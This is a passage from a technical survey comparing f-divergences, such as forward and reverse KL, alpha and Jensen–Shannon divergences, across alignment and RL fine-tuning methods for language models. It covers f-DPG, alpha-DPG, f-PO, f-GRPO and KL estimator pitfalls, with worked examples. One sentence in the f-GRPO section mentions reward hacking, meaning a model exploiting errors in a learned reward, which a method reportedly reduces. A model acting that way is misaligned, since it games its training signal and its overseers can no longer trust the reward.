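∇D_f(π‖p) = E_{y∼π}[f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇log π(y)]

Training weights each sampled output by −f′(π(y)/p(y)) to lower the divergence. Go and colleagues call this weight a pseudo-reward because it replaces the reward in the usual reinforcement learning gradient. Unlike an ordinary reward, it changes with the policy.

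The α-divergences form a continuous path between the two KL directions. In the convention that Kruszewski and colleagues use, the generator is

f_α(t) = (t^α − αt − (1 − α)) / (α(α − 1))

The α-divergence approaches forward KL as α approaches 0 and reverse KL as α approaches 1. At the midpoint, α = 0.5, it is a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance.

The table shows the weights in terms of ρ = p(y)/π(y), shifted so that an output with the right probability has a weight of zero. The Jensen–Shannon weights are doubled so that all the divergences except total variation give small errors about the same weight. This doubling affects only the step size.

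| Divergence | Weight | Output 100 times too common | Output 100 times too rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | ρ − 1 | −0.99 | 99 |
| α = 0.5 | 2(√ρ − 1) | −1.8 | 18 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2 log((1 + ρ)/2) | −1.4 | 7.8 |
| Reverse KL | log ρ | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| Total variation | 0.5 if ρ > 1, −0.5 if ρ < 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Jensen–Shannon lies between the two KL directions in both columns. Its negative weights never go below −1.4, even for an output the target excludes, while reverse KL's have no lower limit. Its positive weights grow only logarithmically, so a single rare sample can't dominate a batch as it can under forward KL.

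Total variation weights each sample by the sign of its error, regardless of size. This protects training from extreme samples, but it makes the gradient mostly noise when the policy is nearly right, because an output that is 1% too common and one that is 1% too rare get opposite weights of full size.

### The best two-token policy

The two-token policy from earlier writes b with probability θ at each position, and its target is (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). The table adds the other divergences to the earlier comparison of forward and reverse KL.

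| Divergence | Best θ | Probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | 0.50 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | 0.50 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | 0.50 |
| Total variation | 0.3 | (0.49, 0.42, 0.09) | 0.58 |
| α = 0.7 | about 0.06 | (0.88, 0.11, 0.004) | 0.89 |
| Reverse KL | about 0.024 | (0.953, 0.047, 0.0006) | 0.95 |

Each asymmetric solution has a mirror image. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.355 at θ = 0.5 and 0.417 at the reverse KL solution, and it falls steadily from θ = 0 to θ = 0.5. So although its weights are intermediate, its best policy is the same as forward KL's, and half of that policy's outputs are bad. The choice is close, however. If the target were the filtered model, (0.5, 0, 0.5), a policy that always wrote the same good output would tie exactly with θ = 0.5, at about 0.432.

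For the α-divergences, θ = 0.5 stays optimal until α is a little above 0.6. The best θ then falls quickly, to about 0.11 at α = 0.65 and 0.06 at α = 0.7. As α goes from 0 to 1, most of the change in the best policy therefore happens over a short range, and where that range lies depends on the target and the model.

Total variation gives a compromise, but an unattractive one. Its best policy matches the target's probability for one good output, produces the other 9% of the time, and fails 42% of the time.

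### The f-DPG algorithm

Go and colleagues turned the general gradient into a training method, f-DPG, which works with any f-divergence and any target whose probabilities are known up to a constant factor. Let P(y) be the unnormalised target, such as π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Each training step works as follows.

1. Sample a batch of texts from the current policy and compute π(y) and P(y) for each.
2. Estimate the normaliser Z as the average of P(y)/π(y), combining this batch with earlier ones. Each batch gives an unbiased estimate, even though the policy keeps changing.
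3. Compute p(y) = P(y)/Z and the pseudo-reward −f′(π(y)/p(y)).
4. Subtract a baseline. For forward KL this is the known constant 1, and for the others it is a moving average of recent pseudo-rewards.
5. Change the parameters in the direction of the average of (pseudo-reward − baseline) × ∇log π(y).

The method reduces to KL-regularised reinforcement learning when f(t) = t log t and the target is p_β, and to the forward KL method that Khalifa and colleagues had used when f(t) = −log t.

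The estimate of Z matters more for some divergences than for others. An error in Z adds a constant to every reverse KL weight and multiplies every forward KL weight by a constant, so for a single prompt neither average gradient changes direction. With total variation, the direction can change. If the estimate is twice the true value, outputs that the policy produces at between half the target's rate and the full rate look too common, so training makes them less likely when it should make them more likely. Jensen–Shannon has a milder form of the same problem.

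### Early results with GPT-2

In 2023, Go and colleagues tested forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon on 13 tasks. Most used GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The tasks included writing with positive sentiment, using a given word, balancing the genders mentioned in biographies, summarising news without inventing names, and generating code that compiles.

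No divergence was best on every task. For positive sentiment, where the target was p_β with β = 0.1, training on reverse KL gave by far the lowest reverse KL and the highest sentiment score, but it did not reduce the other three divergences, and the texts had low entropy. Training on any of the other three reduced all four divergences, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. For gender balance, reverse KL gave the best results, apparently with some loss of diversity.

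Total variation did poorly on a task meant to make the model write about Muslims with as much regard as it showed towards Christians. The original model was already close to the target, and the all-or-nothing weights made the gradient noisy, as one would expect from the table of weights.

Go and colleagues found that Jensen–Shannon often beat forward KL by a wide margin. It also gave one of the best trade-offs between alignment and diversity on every task where they plotted this, and they recommend it as a reasonable default. On news summaries, it came closer to the target than forward KL did. The f-DPG summaries also overlapped more with human-written ones, even though training never used them.

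Go and colleagues expected each method to do best on the divergence it minimised, but found that usually one or two methods did best on all of them. When Jensen–Shannon training ends with a lower forward KL than forward KL training does, the forward KL run must have stopped short of its optimum, which by definition has the lowest forward KL the model can reach. These results therefore don't show that Jensen–Shannon has a better optimum.

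They then repeated the sentiment task with larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Sentiment scores rose with size, but the differences between the divergences persisted and their order stayed roughly the same. We can't tell from this test how much of the difference came from limited capacity, because the reference model grew with the policy and the target changed too.

### α-DPG and the price of a failure

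α-DPG, from Kruszewski and colleagues, uses the f-DPG gradient with an α-divergence, and its target is the filtered model p\*. Reverse KL to p\* is infinite for an ordinary language model, but the α-divergence is finite for every α between 0 and 1. The method can therefore come as close to reverse KL as developers like without replacing p\* by p_β.

Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence splits into two terms:

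D_α(π‖p\*) = (1 − μ_π^α)/(α(1 − α)) + μ_π^α D_α(π_G‖p\*)

Here μ_π is the policy's pass rate and π_G is its distribution among passing outputs. The first term is leakage, and the second measures how far the proportions of the passing outputs are from the right ones. A failure rate of 10% contributes about 0.11 to the first term as α approaches 0, 0.21 at α = 0.5, 1.0 at α = 0.9 and 100 at α = 0.999. The second term approaches a finite limit as α approaches 1.

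When α is close to 1, the penalty for leakage is about 1/(1 − α) per unit of failure probability. The corresponding penalty in reverse KL to p_β was 1/β, so 1 − α acts much like β. A value of α very close to 1 should therefore push a limited model towards a few reliable outputs, for the same reason that a very small β does.

A toy example in the paper has the target (0.5, 0, 0.5) and three candidate policies.

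| Policy | α → 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 34.1 |
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 10.3 |
| (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) | 1.67 | 1.05 | 10.6 |

The nearly uniform policy is the best of the three as α approaches 0 and by far the worst at α = 0.99. The other two fail 10% of the time, but the third almost never writes the first good output. That omission nearly triples the divergence as α approaches 0 but raises it by only about 3% at α = 0.99.

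In practice the pseudo-reward is ρ^(1−α) − 1, capped at 10. Without this cap, training was unstable for α of 0.5 or less. A correct output's advantage over a failing one is ρ^(1−α), up to a maximum of 11. If the policy has made a correct proof 1,000 times too rare, that advantage is 1.007 at α = 0.999, compared with 1 for a proof at the right frequency, so training does almost nothing to correct its frequency. The advantage is 2 at α = 0.9 and reaches the maximum of 11 at α = 0.5 or below.

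The cap also means that the run with α = 0 is not quite forward KL training. At the start of training, if the model solves a problem with probability A, a correct proof of it has ρ = 1/A, so the cap applies to every problem with a pass rate below about 9%, and coverage matters most on these hard problems.

### Precision and coverage in Lean

Kruszewski and colleagues measured the trade-off with the Lean theorem prover described earlier. They also measured variety by calculating the entropy of the premises (lemmas and earlier theorems) that the proofs used.

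| Model | One attempt | At least one of 256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.99 | 70.6% | 82.5% | 2.74 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

As α increases from 0.25 to 0.999, single-attempt success rises by almost ten points, while the number of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from 177 to 163. GRPO without a penalty ended close to the run with α = 0.999, as the theory predicts. Most of the change happens above α = 0.5, where the cap matters less and the penalty for a failure rises steeply.

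α-DPG gives developers a single setting that controls the trade-off, and it produced the highest coverage of any method tested. Its advantage over simpler remedies is smaller. GRPO with a penalty of β = 0.1 was only about one point and two problems behind α = 0. A version of GRPO that gives extra credit for unlikely correct proofs reached 67.7% and 86.0%, nearly the same as α = 0.9. With 200 test problems, a gap of half a percentage point in coverage is a single problem.

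The method needs Z, which here is the reference model's pass rate, for every problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimated it from four samples per problem and found no clear advantage in using 128. One reason may be that an error in Z multiplies ρ^(1−α) by the same factor for every correct proof of a problem. Apart from the cap, the error changes only how much that problem counts relative to others. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from one task and one base model.

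### f-PO and its ablation

*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same family of divergences to fixed preference data. It uses the group weights described earlier for DPO and EXO, where aᵢ comes from the policy and bᵢ from the rewards, and minimises Σᵢ bᵢ f(aᵢ/bᵢ). Setting f(t) = −log t gives DPO, and f(t) = t log t gives EXO. For a single pair with a smoothed label, the loss has its minimum at the same margin, log((1 − ε)/ε), for every strictly convex f. The choice of f can still affect the size of the gradient at other margins and how the model averages conflicting labels.

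They trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue preferences with a range of α-divergences, then with six different divergences. The best result came from α = 0.1. Their α runs opposite to that of Kruszewski and colleagues, so this corresponds to 0.9 in the convention used here, close to EXO and reverse KL. They also swap the names "forward" and "reverse". Jeffrey's divergence, the sum of the two KL directions, was also competitive.

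The table sets f-PO beside DPO and EXO in the GPT-4 comparisons described earlier, as percentages won.

| Method | Summaries, from preferences | Dialogue, from preferences | Summaries, reward model | Dialogue, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.5 | 37.0 | 41.0 | 49.0 |
| EXO | 55.0 | 51.0 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| f-PO | 61.5 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 63.5 |

The DPO and EXO figures come from Ji and colleagues' paper, not from new runs. f-PO beat EXO in three columns and lost in one, by margins of 3.5 to 6.5 points, after a search over α on one of the two datasets. These results are weak evidence that an intermediate divergence works better than EXO. f-PO's larger lead over DPO has the same weakness as EXO's lead over DPO.

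On general chat benchmarks with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, f-PO had the best score on 16 of 20 measures. On AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length, it beat SimPO, the strongest earlier method, by 0.6 to 2.2 points. But these runs used SimPO's implicit reward, which leaves out the reference model π_ref and divides each log-probability by the length of the text. Without π_ref, the policy is no longer matching p_β, so the theorem behind f-PO doesn't cover the version with the best benchmark scores.

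### Matching a distribution within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse*, from May 2026, applies distribution matching to models that solve reasoning problems. Its method is called DMPO but has no connection with the image method of the same name. For each problem, the policy writes a group of G solutions, which get two sets of weights:

target weights: pᵢ ∝ exp(rᵢ/α)

policy weights: qᵢ ∝ exp((1/Lᵢ) log π(yᵢ))

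Here α is a temperature, unrelated to the α-divergences, and Lᵢ is the number of tokens in solution yᵢ. The method adds (λ/G) Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² to the GRPO loss.

The paper presents this as an approximation to forward KL. It also criticises FlowRL, a method by Zhu and colleagues that learns a normaliser, Z, for each target and trains the policy towards the resulting distribution. The paper argues that FlowRL still minimises reverse KL because it can't sample from its target, and so remains prone to dropping solutions. This criticism is convincing when the model has limited capacity, because specifying the target and learning Z doesn't change which available policy has the lowest reverse KL.

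The proposed alternative isn't clearly forward KL either, because squared error stays the same when p and q are exchanged. The paper notes that squared error and KL behave similarly when p and q are close, but the two KL directions also nearly agree then. It rejects forward KL within the group on the ground that the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ could make the gradient explode. But q comes from a softmax, so the gradient of forward KL with respect to each score in that softmax is qᵢ − pᵢ, which never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

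Dividing by length also means that the matching loss can be close to zero when the policy has almost stopped producing a correct solution. Suppose two correct solutions of 1,000 tokens have average log-probabilities that differ by 0.01 per token. Their policy weights are 0.5025 and 0.4975, close to the target's equal split, but the policy produces one of them e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as often as the other. A solution that never appears in a group has no effect on the loss.

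The method nevertheless did better than GRPO. On NP-Bench, a set of hard optimisation problems such as route planning, it scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%, and the paper reports a gain of 2.0% on mathematics. These scores don't measure how many different solutions the policy can produce. They support the added term as an aid to exploration, but they don't compare forward with reverse KL. Running the method with each direction as the group loss, without dividing by length, would provide that comparison.

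### Divergences between good and bad responses

Two further methods from 2026 have f-divergences in their names but use them for another purpose. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) measure the divergence between responses with above-average rewards, D⁺, and responses with below-average rewards, D⁻, neither of which is the policy being trained.

The method rests on a standard formula for estimating a divergence from samples:

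D_f(D⁺‖D⁻) = max over c of E_{y∼D⁺}[c(y)] − E_{y∼D⁻}[f\*(c(y))]

The critic c scores each response, and f\* is the convex conjugate of f. f-GRPO builds the critic from the policy's implicit reward, setting c(y) = g(β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))), where the increasing function g keeps the scores in the range that f\* allows. Maximising the formula raises the probability of responses in D⁺ and lowers that of responses in D⁻. This trains the policy to tell two groups of responses apart, whereas a matching method would train it to make a divergence small.

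The end point also differs. Haldar and colleagues prove that, with suitable choices of g and unlimited samples, the average reward rises in every round until it reaches the highest reward available. The KL-regularised target p_β has a lower average reward than this for any positive β, unless all rewards are equal. Haldar and colleagues also report that f-GRPO improves on GRPO in mathematics, and that a hybrid with preference data reduces reward hacking (exploiting errors in a learned reward) in safety training.

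Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, extended the idea in October to ranked lists of responses. With five responses per prompt, their D⁺ draws 40% of its samples from the top rank, and their D⁻ draws about 54% from the bottom one. If R(y) is the ratio of the two distributions at y, their theorem gives the optimal policy as

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(g⁻¹(f′(R(y)))/β)

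This formula contains f, so changing the divergence can change the optimum even for a policy of unlimited capacity. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, R is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and β = 1. The table shows the odds of the first response against the second, using the standard g for each divergence.

| Divergence between D⁺ and D⁻ | Odds in the optimal policy |
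|---|---|
| Forward KL, reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon | 4 to 1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 2 to 1 |
| Chi-squared | about 20 to 1 |
| Total variation | the second response disappears |

In this respect the method is closer to f-DPO, where changing f also changes the target. The experiments used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The total variation and reverse KL versions recovered the ranking better and generated better text than earlier methods for ranked data. Total variation may have succeeded simply because its more extreme optimum suits these tests.

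"Reverse KL" here means KL(D⁻‖D⁺), a divergence between two sets of training responses. It has the same optimum as forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, so any difference between the three must come from limited capacity, limited data or the path of training. The loss measures how well the implicit reward separates high-ranked from low-ranked responses, with weights from the dataset. It doesn't measure how far the policy is from p_β or p\*, so better results from reverse KL in this setting are no evidence for reverse KL as a matching divergence.

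## Is the divergence the cause, or the samples and the optimiser?

When a model trained on reverse KL outperforms one trained on forward KL, the two have usually also learned from different samples. The code may also have computed the gradient of a quantity other than the intended divergence, or training may have stopped before either model reached its optimum. Work from 2024 to 2026 helps separate these explanations from the effect of the divergence itself.

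### Learning from the model's own outputs

Methods that minimise reverse KL generate new outputs throughout training, while forward KL methods often learn from a fixed dataset. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts alignment methods by whether they sample from the current policy (on-policy sampling) and whether they actively lower the probability of some outputs.

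| Method | Samples from the current policy | Lowers some outputs |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and similar reinforcement learning | yes | yes |
| DPO | no | yes |
| Repeated supervised training on the policy's best outputs | yes | no |
| Supervised training on fixed preferred outputs | no | no |

In tests ranging from toy problems to public preference datasets, methods with either property generally beat supervised training on fixed data, and the two properties had complementary benefits. The properties mattered most when the best outputs were unlikely under the reference model. When those outputs were already likely, supervised training could do well without either.

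The models are now old, but the explanation is still influential. Tajwar and colleagues describe on-policy reinforcement learning and some contrastive methods as mode-seeking, like reverse KL, and argue that mode-seeking objectives move probability between outputs faster. Which objective is faster depends on the starting policy. If the policy is (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) and the target is (0.49, 0.02, 0.49), reverse KL lowers the logit of the bad second output about twice as fast as forward KL does (0.97 against 0.48). But if the policy starts at (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), forward KL raises the logit of the good third output about six times as fast as reverse KL does.

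On-policy sampling can't explain every difference in results between divergences. In Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments with α-DPG, every run sampled from its own policy and produced fewer failing outputs, but coverage was lower in runs where α set the divergence closer to reverse KL.

### Outputs that the data don't cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses the difference between fixed and fresh samples in terms of coverage. It proves that DPO can fail unless one upper bound on π(y)/π_ref(y) holds for every output and every policy. Online reinforcement learning needs such a bound only for policies whose KL(π‖π_ref) is below a certain limit.

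Their counterexample has three outputs. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two equally good outputs and never produces the third, so the comparisons never include it. If β = 0.1 and DPO's implicit reward for each of the first two is too low by only 0.05, the policy gives each of them about 61% of its correct probability. The other 39% of the total goes to the third output. This doesn't affect DPO's loss, which depends only on the difference between the first two outputs' implicit rewards, so the equal errors cancel.

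The reverse KL penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is then infinite, which a developer can discover only by sampling from the policy. The penalty prevents the new output, but only if training measures it on fresh samples. A forward KL penalty would again offer little protection, since KL(π_ref‖π) is only 0.5 nats.

Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on fixed comparisons and adds a reverse KL penalty measured on samples from the policy. They report that it beat DPO on summaries and general chat, and stayed closer to the reference model on the summaries. The samples needed no new preference labels, so the gain didn't come from more preference data.

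### A better bound for reverse KL

Fresh samples also explain a theoretical result that seems to favour reverse KL even when forward KL measures the error. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that there is an ideal policy π\* and that annotators prefer output a to output b with probability

π\*(a)^γ / (π\*(a)^γ + π\*(b)^γ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with reward γ log π\*, so π\* is proportional to exp(r/γ). The reference model plays no part in this target, as in preference matching. The paper analyses three ways to learn π\* from n comparisons:

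1. Fit the policy's probabilities directly to the comparisons, much as DPO does.
2. Fit a reward model, then train the policy to predict the reward model's preferences between pairs (preference distillation).
3. Fit a reward model, then minimise reverse KL to the distribution it implies, using the policy's own samples.

With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants that depend on the range of rewards, KL(π\*‖π) is at most

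direct fitting, or distillation on the same pairs: C_Π log(|Π|/δ) / (γ²n)

reverse KL: log(|Π|/δ)/n + C_R log(|R|/δ) / (γ²n)

|Π| and |R| are the numbers of available policies and reward models. C_Π and C_R measure how much an error on the comparison data can grow when we look at the target's outputs instead. As an illustration, take γ = 1, log|Π| = 1,000, log|R| = 50, C_Π = 100 and C_R = 10, and ignore δ. The bounds are then 100,000/n and 1,500/n. Reverse KL has the better bound because only the small reward model has to extrapolate from the comparisons.

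The proof assumes that the policy class contains π\*, so it doesn't cover limited capacity. It also assumes that the class contains every distribution the reward model can express, so forward and reverse KL to the learned target have the same exact minimiser. The advantage therefore comes from being able to train the policy on as many fresh samples as needed, and a forward KL method with samples from the learned target should share it. According to the paper, such samples are intractable to get in general, so reverse KL has the advantage in practice.

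The experiments fit this reading. *Beyond RLHF* used GPT-4 to judge summaries from Pythia models against human-written ones, with three seeds. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Reward model | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | 47.3 | 55.6 |
| Direct fitting, with a KL penalty | no | 49.1 | 59.0 |
| Preference distillation | yes | 73.8 | 83.9 |
| Reverse KL | yes | 73.0 | 84.0 |
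| Standard KL-regularised reinforcement learning | yes | 72.0 | 82.0 |

Preference distillation minimises a forward KL between preference probabilities, and it did as well as reverse KL. Methods with a reward model beat those without one by more than 20 points. Direct fitting is also a later test of Song and colleagues' argument, since it measured its penalty on fresh samples. It ended about half as far from the reference model as DPO did (for the smaller model, 31 nats against 64).

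### When the code follows another gradient

Two runs with the same stated penalty can also differ because of how the code estimates it. Developers usually estimate KL(π‖π_ref) from the policy's samples with one of three formulas that John Schulman popularised:

k1 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

k2 = ½ [log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]²

k3 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1

The ratio π_ref/π averages 1 under the policy, so k1 and k3 both have the right average value. k3 is popular because it is never negative and usually less noisy. But the gradient of an average over the policy's samples has two parts:

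∇E_{y∼π}[k] = E_{y∼π}[∇k] + E_{y∼π}[k ∇log π(y)]

The second part arises because changing the parameters changes which outputs the policy samples. If a developer adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation gives only the first part. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out the result for each formula. The table adds an example with the policy (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and a uniform reference model, for which KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.486.

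| Added to the loss | Average value | Divergence that training lowers | Change in the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.486 | none | (0, 0, 0) |
| k2 | 0.444 | KL(π‖π_ref) | (−0.31, 0.19, 0.12) |
| k3 | 0.486 | KL(π_ref‖π) | (−0.47, 0.18, 0.28) |

k1 has the right value but no effect on average, because the mean of ∇log π under the policy is zero. k2 has the wrong value and the right gradient. k3 has the right value, but its gradient belongs to the forward KL penalty, which Tang and Munos call "reverse KL". They note that this is an accident of the noise-reducing term π_ref/π − 1. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the average value of k3 unchanged but multiplies the gradient by the same constant.

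In a test with 100 possible outputs, the k3 loss took the policy to the optimum of the forward KL penalty instead of p_β. But with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems and β = 0.001, k3 and the correct gradient gave similar reward at each distance from the reference model. Tang and Munos suspect that this is because the policy had stayed close to the reference model, where forward and reverse KL nearly agree.

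Code for language models usually applies k3 to each token. The k3 loss then pulls each next-token distribution towards the reference model's with a forward KL, but it averages over partial texts written by the policy. The forward KL for whole texts, KL(π_ref‖π), would average over partial texts written by the reference model. GRPO's usual penalty is therefore neither a reverse KL nor, strictly, a forward KL on whole texts, so the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derived may not apply to it.

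### Reward or loss

Developers can also subtract the estimate from the reward, which gives only the second part of the gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with RLOO.

| Estimator and place | Penalty that training follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | stable, highest scores |
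| k1 in the loss | none, with added noise | often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) minus a per-token forward KL | partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | per-token forward KL | stable, lower scores |

Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to bias and noise. Based on the formulas, a more specific reason seems to be that k3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model in forward KL. In the example above, it would change the logits by (0.15, 0.01, −0.16), making the most common output more common and the rarest one rarer, so the penalty would reduce the variety it is meant to preserve.

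Comparing the two stable versions is close to comparing a reverse KL penalty with a per-token forward KL penalty. At β = 0.05, the reverse KL version of Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, in relative terms. For Llama, the relative gains were 16% and 4%. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and this version also beat k3 in the loss alone, so the k3 formula itself isn't the cause of the lower scores.

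The strength of the penalty may explain some of the gap. Scores fell as β rose, and the same β can restrain the policy more under a forward KL penalty, as it did in the three-output example. A fair comparison would tune β separately for each penalty. The scores are also average accuracies, so they don't show which version covers more solutions.

### The forward and reverse ablation of FRPO

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, point out that a per-token loss also misses how an early token affects the size of later penalties by influencing what the model writes next. Their method, FRPO, therefore gives each token the reward signal from GRPO minus β times the sum of log(π/π_ref) over that token and all later ones.

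Yao and colleagues found that training collapsed when they put the penalty in GRPO's reward, which seems to contradict Shah and colleagues. The likely reason is that GRPO scales rewards by their standard deviation, and including the penalty in the reward distorts that scaling. RLOO doesn't scale rewards this way, and FRPO avoids the problem by adding the penalty after the scaling.

They also compared forward and reverse KL penalties on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The terms mean the same there as here, although both penalties are applied per token to the policy's own texts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts. The baseline is a correction based on the average penalty and the remaining length of the text.

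| k3 penalty in FRPO | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 75.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 70.6 | 53.1 | 46.4 |
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 79.2 | 58.6 | 48.0 |
| Forward KL, with baseline | 75.2 | 20.7 | 10.5 | 72.7 | 52.5 | 46.9 |
| Reverse KL, with baseline | 68.3 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 76.4 | 54.1 | 47.8 |

Without the baseline, reverse KL did better on five of the six benchmarks. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps the policy more random than is useful for mathematics. Broader coverage should help success over 16 attempts, so this result is some evidence against expecting a forward KL penalty to improve that measure. But adding the baseline lowered the reverse KL score on MATH500 by more than 16 points, while switching between forward and reverse KL without the baseline changed the score by about nine. Because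 the results are so sensitive to an implementation detail, testing one model isn't enough to settle the question. The ablation also provides no evidence about matching divergences.

### Collapse during training

A further possibility is that reward maximisation itself narrows the policy and the choice of KL has little to do with it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* supports this with a theorem about a policy that has a separate logit for each outcome. Under gradient ascent on average reward in infinitely small steps, the probabilities of any two outcomes satisfy

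d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the current average. This is the feedback described earlier, in which the more likely of two equally rewarded good outputs pulls ahead.

According to the paper, the ratio between the two passing outputs grows exponentially, but its equation implies slower growth, because the advantages and therefore the updates shrink as the policy improves. In the earlier example, the ratio was 8:1 once failures had fallen to 1%, and it reaches about 72:1 when they fall to 0.01%. From then on it grows roughly with the square root of training time. Stopping early would prevent much of the collapse with little loss of reward.

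The claim that collapse is inevitable also applies only without a penalty. With any positive β, the best unrestricted policy keeps the reference model's ratio, which is 2:1 in this example. A policy that has drifted can be very slow to return to that ratio, and its speed depends on the direction of KL. Suppose the target is (2/3, 1/3) and the policy has drifted to (0.999, 0.001). A step on forward KL raises the second output's logit by 0.33, while a step on reverse KL raises it by only 0.006. The divergence therefore helps to determine the training path, so the path is not a fully separate explanation.

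The paper's grid experiment shows a collapse that limited capacity doesn't explain. The policy moves through a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions and receives a reward that depends on where it stops. GRPO and FlowRL both concentrated on a single region, despite an entropy bonus. The paper's own method, which divides rewards by outcome probabilities, covered all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. All three used the same architecture, so the network could represent something close to the target. FlowRL minimises reverse KL to that target, so its failure must come mostly from training. In a four-dimensional grid, the gap was much smaller (0.00052 against 0.00037).

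### Do both directions agree after enough training?

In distillation, the teacher is a fixed target, so KL between student and teacher is a matching divergence. Wu, Tao and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) that forward and reverse KL reach the same solution with enough training. As with any fixed target, this is guaranteed only if the student can reproduce the teacher's next-token probabilities, which a much smaller student may be unable to do.

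*Distillation Scaling Laws* and other later results show differences but don't settle whether the divergence causes them. Tang and Munos distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one, using texts generated by the student in every run. The correct per-token gradient for reverse KL steadily lowered the reverse KL from student to teacher, while the k3 loss, a per-token forward KL, made little progress. This difference can't come from using fixed data in one run and fresh samples in the other, since the student generated the texts in both.

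The result could still come from noise, since k3's gradient contains the ratio π_ref/π, which is sometimes very large. Tang and Munos also measured only reverse KL, and forward KL training should do worse on that measure even if it works perfectly. To test Wu and colleagues' claim, researchers would have to train both students until their losses stop falling and measure both divergences, then repeat the test with a student as large as the teacher. If limited capacity is responsible, the gap should remain for the small student and disappear for the large one.

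### An experiment that varies only the divergence

A similar test is practical in alignment when the reward is yes-or-no, because researchers can then sample exactly from p_β. They draw outputs from the reference model, keep every output that passes, and keep each failure with probability exp(−1/β). If 10% of the reference model's outputs pass and β = 0.1, this takes about ten attempts per sample.

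Each training batch would then contain equal numbers of samples from the policy and the target. If m(y) = ½π(y) + ½p_β(y) is the resulting mixture, the two methods differ only in the weight they put on ∇log π(y):

forward KL: p_β(y)/m(y)

reverse KL: (π(y)/m(y)) log(p_β(y)/π(y))

Neither p_β/m nor π/m can exceed 2, so a single rare sample can't dominate the forward KL gradient as it does when all samples come from the policy. Both runs would use the same target, reference model, prompts and number of samples. Each would use several random seeds and have its own learning-rate search, because the two gradients differ in size.

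To test whether a difference comes from the optimum or from the path taken during training, the researchers would continue training each final policy on the other divergence and then switch back. Suppose the original reverse KL run ends with few distinct solutions. If reverse KL training that starts from the forward KL policy also ends with those few solutions, and losing the others lowers the reverse KL, the reverse KL optimum is probably narrow. If the new run keeps the extra solutions and reaches a lower reverse KL than the original run, the original run had got stuck, as Dymetman's did before he started it from the solution for a moderate β.

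To test the role of misspecification, researchers could repeat this comparison with the same target while varying how many parameters the policy can change, for example by training low-rank adapters of different ranks. If the gap between the two final policies shrank as the rank rose, that would point to limited capacity, whereas a gap that stayed the same size even when both policies could get very close to the target would point to the optimiser.
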